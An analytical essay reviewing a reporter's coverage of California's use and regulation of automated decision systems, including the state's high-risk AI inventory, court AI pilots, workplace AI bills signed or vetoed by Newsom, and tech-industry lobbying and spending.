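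The 2026 story understates the freeze by about half a million claims, because 600,000 is only the number the department froze by mistake and later cleared. The other 500,000 can't be assumed to be fraudulent. The Legislative Analyst's Office pointed out that the department counted claims as fraudulent when workers did not confirm their identity, though many of those workers had already run out of benefits and others may have given up in frustration.

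Officials were also responsible, because they chose to cut off payments to the people on the software's list before asking any questions. The Legislative Analyst thought the department could have given people 30 days' notice first, which would have spared most legitimate claimants without any change to the algorithm.

The same report contains a precedent that Johnson did not use. AB 302 left the department to interpret a reporting requirement for itself, as a 2020 law had done three years earlier. That law required the department to tell the Legislature how many workers it had found ineligible. The department reported 705,000 disqualified or denied claims, although over the same period it had disqualified 3.4 million for procedural reasons alone, mostly because of missing identity documents. It explained that it had read "found ineligible" to exclude procedural disqualifications.

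### The second inventory

In June 2026 the California Department of Technology gave a different answer in its *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory*. The department said it surveyed 182 agencies, received 175 responses and excused the other seven. Four agencies reported a total of eight high-risk systems, of which six were in use, one was in development and one had been discontinued.

| System in use | Agency | What it produces | What it affects |
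|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Corrections and Rehabilitation | Scores for needs such as drug treatment or housing | Rehabilitation plans and referrals |
| California Static Risk Assessment (CSRA) | Corrections and Rehabilitation | A score from 1 to 5 for the risk of a felony arrest within three years of parole | Program places and parole supervision |
| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Corrections and Rehabilitation | A recommended response to a violation, and advice on whether to end parole | Sanctions and discharge from parole |
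| Proctorio | California State University | A rating of a student's behavior during a remote exam | Cheating accusations |
| Turnitin AI Writing Detection Tool | California State University | The likelihood that AI wrote an assignment | Academic integrity reviews |
| Thomson Reuters Unemployment Insurance Fraud Detect | Employment Development Department | A high, medium or low fraud risk | Whether staff ask a claimant for more information |

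The system in development, at the Department of Cannabis Control, uses an OpenAI model to judge from a photograph whether cannabis packaging breaks rules against appealing to children. The discontinued one was a customized chatbot that a Cal State campus tried in 2025 to pick job applicants who met minimum qualifications.

Johnson covered the release in *California Admits Using High-Risk AI* and pointed out that agencies had used some of these systems for years. He reported the technology department's explanation that it had examined agencies' responses more thoroughly this time and met with them to ask questions. His first story came out between the two surveys, but the timing alone doesn't show that the story caused the change.

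The department's explanation accounts for less than it seems to. The department said it interviewed agencies that had reported a high-risk system, asking whether the relevant features were switched on, whether the system significantly affected real people, and whether staff acted on its output at once or used it in a longer review. These questions could rule out systems that didn't belong in the inventory, but they couldn't find systems at agencies that had reported none. The department also let agencies add systems after the deadline, but left that decision to them.

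The interviews did lead agencies to withdraw some systems. Johnson wrote that they had withdrawn six, but the inventory lists seven from six agencies, because the transportation department withdrew two. Most of the withdrawals look reasonable. They include traffic research tools, a cybersecurity product and security cameras whose automated features the agency had turned off.

Deciding what counts as a significant effect is harder. Unemployment benefits are not among the six areas the law names, which might explain why the Employment Development Department answered no the first time. In 2026 it reported its fraud software under a category it added, "unemployment insurance", and the technology department accepted this. Yet the technology department also wrote that the six areas leave out others, such as "tax-related" systems. The law introduces its list with "including", so it makes little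 sense to accept unemployment and cannabis licensing as additions but exclude taxes.

Copeland and Glaberson named two systems that they said should have appeared. One is an assessment that has led the state to reduce home care for disabled people. The other predicts the "risk" of patients in Medi-Cal, the state's health insurance program for people with low incomes. They concluded that transparency laws fail even to inform the public, and that an inventory makes automated decisions seem normal. They are right that nobody verifies the "no" answers. But the 2026 entries contain facts that people affected by automated systems, particularly people in prison, could use.

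### COMPAS and the other prison score

Johnson has described COMPAS as a tool that assigns recidivism scores, which predict whether someone will commit another crime. The prison agency says COMPAS is instead a needs assessment built on a 74-question interview, and that a high score for substance abuse, for example, leads to a referral for treatment. The agency's "primary risk predictor" is CSRA, which relies on fixed facts such as age, gender and past convictions.

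The agency doesn't keep to this distinction itself. Its entry for COMPAS also mentions identifying "High Risk" people for closer parole supervision and letting counselors adjust a person's "risk level". Johnson's label is imprecise but not baseless, and his main point holds because both tools are now in the inventory and the agency had reported neither the year before.

The label matters more for the charge of racial bias. CalMatters (2025) wrote cautiously that COMPAS "has been reported to be racially biased", while a newspaper that republished the story printed that it "has a documented history of racial bias". The best-known evidence is a 2016 ProPublica analysis of COMPAS risk scores in Broward County, Florida. That analysis is a good reason to test California's version, but it can't show that needs scores in California prisons are also racially biased. The prison agency's entry mentions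 periodic validation studies by outside researchers but gives no results by race.

Johnson concentrated on COMPAS and missed the more consequential score, the CSRA. People with a CSRA score of 5 cannot enter the state's community reentry programs, and parole agents supervise them as "High Control". The agency says it cannot change an automated CSRA score, and anyone who thinks theirs is wrong must appeal to the county that reported the criminal history. The score also feeds into the parole tracking system, so one mistaken conviction record could affect whether a person leaves prison early for a reentry program, how they are punished for a parole violation and when their parole ends. Because the CSRA predicts arrests rather than crimes, it may partly measure where police make arrests.

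Johnson mentioned in the June story that SB 1248, a bill to stop state employees from basing a decision solely on an automated decision system, had died in the appropriations process the month before. The bill might have changed little for most of the six systems, since agencies already say that a person reviews the output. The rule on reentry programs appears to be an exception, because the score determines the result even though an official applies the rule.

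The university and unemployment entries are similarly uneven. Cal State acknowledges that outside studies have found false positives in AI writing detection, especially for non-native English speakers, and requires a human review before any discipline. The Employment Development Department says it monitors false positives and would analyze any bias it detected, but it doesn't describe a test for detecting bias.

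### Generative AI

Johnson also looked at what the inventory leaves out, much of which is *generative AI*, software that produces text, images or other content. In 2025 he listed state projects to answer the public's questions about wildfires, manage traffic safety, speed up rebuilding after the Los Angeles fires and help tax agency employees answer businesses' questions. A 2023 state report had warned that generative AI can produce convincing but false answers and give different answers to the same question.

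Newsom had ordered a separate inventory of high-risk generative AI in late 2023. Johnson asked for a copy, and the technology department refused. Vitaliy Panych, the state's chief information security officer, called releasing it an unnecessary security risk. That risk could justify withholding a document that described network defenses, but the inventory covers much the same kind of information that AB 302 requires the state to publish about other systems.

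The largest project is Poppy, an assistant that the technology department built for state employees. They can use several companies' language models through one state-run platform to draft documents, research policy or build their own AI tools. The pilot began in September 2025. By the time Poppy became available to departments statewide on July 1, 2026, more than 2,700 employees in over 70 departments had used it, according to the California Department of Technology's *Poppy* (2026).

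Leaving Poppy out of the inventory is probably correct under the law, because drafting a memo does not produce a score or recommendation about a person. But tools that employees build with Poppy may belong there. The discontinued Cal State system was also a general chatbot until someone customized it to screen job applicants, which made it high-risk. If a state employee makes a similar tool in Poppy, the inventory will include it only if the agency notices it and decides that it qualifies.

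In December 2025, Newsom announced new work with technology policy experts and the deployment of Poppy (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom launches new initiatives to partner with tech policy experts*, 2025). Shortly before Poppy's statewide release, news came out that the state would make Anthropic's Claude available to all its agencies (GovTech, *CDT's AI Assistant, Poppy, Goes Mainstream*). California is now a customer of a company it also regulates under SB 53. Johnson had noted in June that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking government contracts as they prepared to go public. He also noted that the inventory omits Cal State's contract with OpenAI for a version of ChatGPT, although it includes the software Cal State uses to catch students who submit AI writing.

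### Courts and police

AB 302 does not apply to the judicial branch. In May 2026, Mihalovich and Johnson reported in *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* that superior courts in Los Angeles and Riverside counties were testing a tool from the company Learned Hand. The tool combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to write research memos and draft orders. Six Los Angeles judges and their research attorneys were using it, mainly for civil cases, under a contract worth about $314,000. Riverside had a $10,000 agreement and had given access to seven attorneys, who did not use the tool to draft rulings.

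The two reporters relied mainly on contracts and emails, so this is one of Johnson's better-documented stories. The Los Angeles contract lets the court test the tool on motions to suppress evidence and on convicted people's requests for relief. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, called these "two incredibly important motions" and did not want to risk an AI error in a case that could send someone to prison.

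Two judges, speaking anonymously, described a luncheon where colleagues said the tool might one day help with petitions under the Racial Justice Act. That 2020 law lets people challenge convictions or sentences tainted by racial bias. One of the two feared that judges would get "stuck to that initial analysis". Johnson had described the same automation bias in wrongful arrests, where the initial analysis was a face match rather than a draft ruling.

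Shlomo Klapper, Learned Hand's founder, and David Slayton, the Los Angeles court's executive officer, denied any plan to use the tool for these petitions. A court spokesperson later confirmed that the contract allowed this use but said the work had not started. That doesn't contradict the denials, since a contract can allow a use nobody plans. But Klapper had emailed Riverside officials citing the Racial Justice Act as an example of work that might cause courts "the most pain", so the idea had come from the company as well as from judges at a lunch.

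Klapper argued that courts face more work than new staff could handle, and that people can test a machine for bias more easily than they can test a judge. The second argument is serious, but it depends on people seeing the test results, which his company had not published. The Los Angeles court would not describe its criteria for expansion in detail. It said it tested the tool only on motions judges had already decided, though the contract also allows live cases. Both courts require disclosure only when AI writes an entire document, so a litigant might never learn that AI wrote most of one. Neither court would say whether the people in the test cases knew about the testing.

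The problem may soon extend well beyond two counties. About a dozen of the 51 superior courts that had answered CalMatters' records requests said they used AI tools from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or Microsoft.

AB 302 also excludes local police, because it covers only state agencies. The inventory would omit a city police department's facial recognition software, even though Johnson's earlier reporting at WIRED had shown that a false match can put an innocent person in jail. It would also omit local license plate readers, which are cameras that record passing cars. Some of these might be left out even if the law covered local police, because a camera that only stores plates and locations doesn't score or classify anyone. The California Highway Patrol and the state Department of Justice must answer the survey, and they have reported no high-risk systems in either inventory.

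San José and San Francisco have begun publishing their own AI inventories. CalMatters is compiling one that will cover both state and local agencies, and in June 2026 Johnson asked readers to send him examples for it.

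## His coverage of automated decisions, workplace AI and tech lobbying

AB 302 gives people no way to learn that software has scored them, and it doesn't cover private companies. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has repeatedly tried to pass a law that would fill both gaps. CalMatters covered her attempts closely, though Johnson may not have written every story.

### The right to know about an automated decision

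Bauer-Kahan's 2024 bill, AB 2930, would have required developers to assess their systems for discrimination and send the results to the state's Civil Rights Department. It would also have made using a discriminatory system illegal, with a fine of $25,000 per violation. The bill originally covered housing, finance, insurance and health care, among other areas, but the Senate Appropriations Committee narrowed it to employment and Bauer-Kahan withdrew it, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New 'Code' of Conduct*. The narrowed bill would have added little, because the Civil Rights Department and the California Privacy Protection Agency were already writing rules that would cover hiring.

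Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied on AB 2930, as they had on SB 1047. AB 2930 also drew opposition from nearly 100 companies in other industries, including the insurer Blue Shield of California, the drugmaker Pfizer and the dating app company Bumble. A bill on automated decisions affects anyone who buys scoring software, not just the few developers affected by a frontier-model bill such as SB 1047. The European Union lobbied in favor of AB 2930. Gerard de Graaf, who ran the EU's San Francisco office, met the legislators behind three California bills, including this one, hoping to bring state law closer to the EU's AI Act.

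In 2025, Bauer-Kahan introduced a broader bill, AB 1018. It would have required businesses and government agencies to tell people when using an automated system to make an important decision about them, such as whether to rent them an apartment, admit them to a school, or hire, promote or fire them. The bill also covered health care, criminal justice, government benefits, lending and insurance. People could have had errors corrected within 30 days. Developers would have had to test for bias, and those who didn't could have been fined up to $25,000 per violation or sued by public authorities.

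More than 70 opponents fought the bill, according to LAist's *Why California backed off again from ambitious AI regulation*. Hospitals, Kaiser Permanente and the medical software company Epic Systems argued that it would harm patient care and raise costs, partly by forcing developers to hire outside auditors. The trade group TechNet ran video ads claiming it would slow job growth. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected to costs "well beyond [California's] borders". Other business groups complained that the bill's language was sweeping. That complaint has some force, because the same duties would have applied to a landlord's tenant score, a hospital's software and a court's assessment of a defendant.

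The Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, was the least expected opponent. It estimated the cost to the state at up to $300 million a year, and a policy leader in the judiciary warned that courts might have to stop using pretrial risk scores. This is a serious practical objection, but a defendant waiting in jail has as good a reason as almost anyone to know about a score and challenge it.

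Legislative staff also expected the bill to cost state agencies, local agencies and courts hundreds of millions of dollars. Bauer-Kahan said this surprised her because CalMatters had reported that state agencies did not use automated decision systems widely. The estimates did not stop the bill, which passed the Assembly and two Senate committees in 2025. Late amendments exempted generative AI models and put off the developer audits until 2030. In the last hours of the session, Bauer-Kahan made it a two-year bill, which postponed it to 2026.

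She said the pause would allow more talks with Newsom and the bill's opponents. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, a sponsor of the bill, said she had seen more lobbyists trying to kill it that week than she had seen working against any other AI bill. She also thought the bill could have passed, and that supporters stopped to work with the governor. If she is right, the immediate obstacle was the prospect of a veto. Lobbying may have made a veto more likely, but the number of lobbyists in the Senate can't show whether it did.

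AB 1018 appears to have died in 2026, though how it ended is less clear. Alajaji (2026) notes in *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* that the two-year session is over, and nothing in the governor's summary of the AI laws he signed on the last day resembles the bill.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who audits algorithms, had doubted that state agencies had the resources to enforce AB 1018. She still valued the bill's notice requirement, because people can't appeal the loss of an apartment to software if they don't know software was responsible. The privacy agency's rules were a partial substitute for the bill at best. By the fall of 2025, the agency had narrowed its draft, which no longer covered advertising based on people's online behavior.

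### The No Robo Bosses Act

Newsom cited those same rules as a reason to veto another bill, SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which Senator Jerry McNerney had introduced in March 2025. It would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. It would also have barred them from using one to punish union organizing or infer a worker's religion, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). Employers would have had to disclose a system 30 days before using it. Days before the final votes, McNerney removed the bill's right for workers to appeal and its ban on predicting their political beliefs or emotional state.

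Newsom vetoed the bill on October 13, 2025, despite the cuts. He wrote that he shared McNerney's concern but that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools", HR Dive reported. He also feared that employers would lose a useful way to reward good workers, and thought the bill failed to address actual misuse. He wanted to see how well the existing regulations worked before adding a law, according to the CHRO Association, which represents personnel executives. His objection to the notices is a good one, because if employers must announce every scheduling or sorting tool, workers will probably stop reading the notices, including notices about software that might get them fired.

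In February 2026, leaders of the national AFL-CIO, the California Labor Federation and unions in several other states told Newsom that his decisions on AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president. Johnson described the warning in *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (2026), his report on the governor's last day to act on bills.

By then McNerney had a new version, SB 947, which bars employers from relying *solely* on an automated decision system to discipline or fire anyone. No other state has such a ban, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). An employer that relies *primarily* on such a system must have a person corroborate its output, tell the worker about the system when announcing the decision and, if asked, describe the worker's data that the system used. Employers may not retaliate against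 workers who use these rights.

Employers must now give notice after a decision hurts someone, rather than whenever they use a tool, which addresses much of Newsom's complaint about SB 7. The corroboration rule also prevents a manager from simply approving the score, because the manager must use "relevant supporting information", according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Police in Detroit failed to corroborate a face match when they treated a lineup built around it as independent evidence.

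But the employer decides whether it relied primarily on the software. If it concludes that a manager made the decision and the score only helped, it doesn't have to notify the worker, who may never learn that there was a score. State agencies had much the same freedom when they answered the AB 302 survey. SB 947 also lost its appeals process, its coverage of contractors and workers' right to sue for compliance before it passed, as Johnson reported in the version of his story that Lost Coast Outpost published as *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026). Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation, told CalMatters that "it should be a stronger bill".

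The California Chamber of Commerce still opposed it. The Chamber complained of "overly broad definitions or undefined standards", according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). An employer could reasonably ask how much weight a manager can give a productivity score before the company has relied "primarily" on it. This vagueness might let one company avoid the law, and it could also expose a more careful company to penalties.

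### What Newsom signed on September 30

Johnson's story changed as Governor Newsom worked through the bills that day. In early versions, Johnson wrote that Newsom had "skipped over" several union-backed bills, under a headline that labor got "only some" of what it wanted. He counted eight bills on the unions' list in one early version and nine in another. In the final version, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (2026), he reported that the unions had won seven of nine and Newsom had vetoed two. Lost Coast Outpost's republished copy kept the old headline and still described the two health care bills as undecided.

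| Bill | Main provision | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | No firing or discipline based solely on an automated system | Signed |
| SB 951 | Mass layoff notices must include information about AI when automation is a substantial cause | Signed |
| AB 1331 | No surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms | Signed |
| AB 1883 | Limits on tools that infer workers' emotions or collect neural data | Signed |
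| AB 1979 | Licensed professionals, not AI, make decisions about patient care | Signed |
| SB 903 | Limits on replacing mental health workers with AI | Vetoed |
| AB 2575 | Protection from retaliation for health workers who reject an AI recommendation | Vetoed |

The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) listed the five signed bills in its announcement. The other two wins in Johnson's count were presumably bills Newsom had signed earlier in September. One may be AB 1609, which the Communications Workers sponsored. It requires businesses to provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request.

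Some of these laws include protections that labor sought but didn't win in 2025. AB 1883 restores part of what McNerney had cut from SB 7, including the limits on emotion tracking. A broader version of AB 1331, which covered locker rooms and lactation rooms and limited surveillance in break rooms, had failed that year. Johnson quoted Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente, where software designed to score her empathy has trouble with her hoarse voice. She called the signings "a big win for us", despite the vetoes.

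The vetoes leave a gap in health care. AB 1979 lets clinicians use their own judgment when software recommends something else, and AB 2575 would have protected those who did. Without AB 2575, a nurse who lawfully overrides an AI recommendation has less protection if a supervisor objects. Azra Bihorac's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) points out that the bill also dealt with who is responsible when a clinician follows the software.

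The unions' threat to Newsom is well documented because they made it in public, but its effect is unclear. Newsom vetoed SB 7, then signed its successor after hearing from the unions, and Johnson wrote that the signings may help him in an expected presidential campaign. But the successor was narrower and met some of his stated objections, so he might have signed it anyway. He also rejected two bills on the unions' list.

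### Training data and children's chatbots

Lawmakers have passed narrower AI bills more easily. In 2024, the year AB 2930 failed, the Legislature passed a bill requiring AI developers to disclose information about their training data. De Graaf welcomed it as a step toward European policy. Artists and researchers may be able to use the disclosures to find out what went into a model, but rejected tenants won't learn from them that a landlord used one.

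California has passed stronger laws to protect children. Senator Steve Padilla's bill on companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, reached the governor in 2025. On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, which adds protections for minors and requires chatbot operators to get independent child safety audits, according to WilmerHale. The state's two general audit laws of 2026 let companies decide whether to hire an auditor. Under SB 1119, a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting on the child's behalf, can also sue. WilmerHale found no similar right in the other bills it reviewed.

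### How Google fought a browser privacy bill

Companies usually oppose a bill by registering a position, sending lawmakers a letter and testifying at hearings. In September 2025, The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill, officially* showed how a company can fight a bill without doing any of these things in its own name. The story mentions questions from "a Markup and CalMatters reporter", who may or may not have been Johnson.

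AB 566, by Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, would require browsers to offer a setting that automatically tells every website not to share the user's personal information with third parties. Californians already had the right to refuse such sharing under a 2018 law, but they had to do it one business at a time. Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo offered the setting, but Google's Chrome, the world's most widely used browser, was not required to.

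In April 2025, Google emailed small business owners on one of its mailing lists and asked them to sign a petition against the bill, which it said would "hurt your ability to use online ads to reach customers". One recipient, Navah Hopkins of Rhode Island, thought the email misled people into believing they would lose Google's advertising tools altogether.

The petition's official author was the Connected Commerce Council, a lobbying group that lists Google and Amazon as funders and partners. Google's name was not on the petition. The council claimed in 2022 to represent 15,000 small businesses, but many of the companies in a membership directory it published that year told Politico that they weren't members.

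Lowenthal didn't know about the email until the reporter asked him. Google took no public position on AB 566. It had registered to lobby on 17 California bills that year and stated a position on one. It reported paying $2,500 to TechNet and almost $100,000 for lobbying to the California Chamber of Commerce, which led the open opposition. Sean McMorris of California Common Cause, which campaigns for open government, asked what the Chamber's money was for if not AB 566. It may have been for other bills, since the Chamber lobbies on a great many and Google had an interest in at least 16 others. Neither Google nor the Chamber would explain the payments.

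The bill's opponents had reasonable arguments. The Chamber said the bill was unclear, hard to carry out and likely to cover browsers that ordinary consumers don't use. It also said that browsers already competed on privacy. For a small shop, targeted ads can be the only affordable way to find customers, and a setting that people turn on once and forget might put many of them out of reach. Michelle Mak, who owns a baby products store, worried that a customer who was tired of her emails would also miss her discounts. Her example is a weak objection to the bill, because the setting covers data sharing with other companies, not a store's own mailing list.

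Before the final floor vote on AB 566, Lowenthal delayed the bill's effective date to 2027 and added liability protections for browser companies. When asked who had wanted the changes, he credited "colleagues and stakeholders" and said that a previously vetoed bill needs some compromise. The Legislature passed the bill, and Newsom signed it in October 2025.

The emails and the petition are good evidence that Google organized opposition without making its role public, but not that the campaign worked. Lowenthal said his office never received the signatures or heard from the business owners, and the bill became law. The liability protections are the most likely sign of industry influence because they benefit browser companies, but nobody has shown that Google asked for them or that the petition helped.

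The Markup is less careful when it says Google "successfully blocked" a similar bill the year before with the same kind of email. Newsom vetoed that bill, but his stated objection was to regulators making design decisions for mobile operating systems, while Google's email had warned about the cost of advertising. The veto suited Google, which makes Android, but Newsom may have had other reasons for it. AB 566 dropped the mobile requirement, and this probably did more to get it signed than anything in the dispute over advertising.

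Edward Walker, a UCLA sociologist who studies how companies mobilize their users, told The Markup that the practice works only when users care about the issue themselves, and that careless appeals can backfire. As a small example, Hopkins thought the email was misleading.

### What the companies spend

The Google story concerns one bill. A CalMatters analysis, which may not be Johnson's, found that AI and cryptocurrency companies spent more than $39 million on California politics in 2025, according to Route Fifty's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics*. The total combines lobbying, campaign contributions and *behested payments*, which are donations a company makes to a nonprofit at an official's request.

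Meta accounted for nearly $30 million of the 2025 total, including $20 million it put into a political committee it had created to support candidates who favor fewer AI regulations. Much of the total was therefore set aside for the 2026 elections. Meta spent at least $4.6 million on lobbying, its most in any year since it began lobbying in Sacramento in 2010. It also made 34 behested payments worth $1.2 million, some at Newsom's request. His spokesperson said such public donations to independent charities don't influence state decisions.

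The AI laboratories spent far less, with OpenAI reporting a little over $155,000 for lobbying and Anthropic a little over $200,000. Google's lobbying spending fell to about $3.5 million from $10 million in 2024, when the company was fighting AI regulations and a bill to fund journalism.

These amounts don't correspond closely to legislative results. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which Meta and Google opposed, but he signed SB 53 and AB 566 the following year, when Meta was spending more than ever. AB 1018 stalled amid opposition from hospitals and courts as well as technology companies. Jim Ross, a veteran campaign consultant, told CalMatters that $39 million is not a huge amount in statewide politics, though it puts these companies on par with the oil and gas industry.

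Catherine Bracy, TechEquity's founder, thinks the money works mainly as a threat, because legislators see what a company has saved up and worry that it will pay for a campaign against them. This is plausible but hard to test with spending records, since a company that frightens a legislator into weakening a bill may never have to spend the money.
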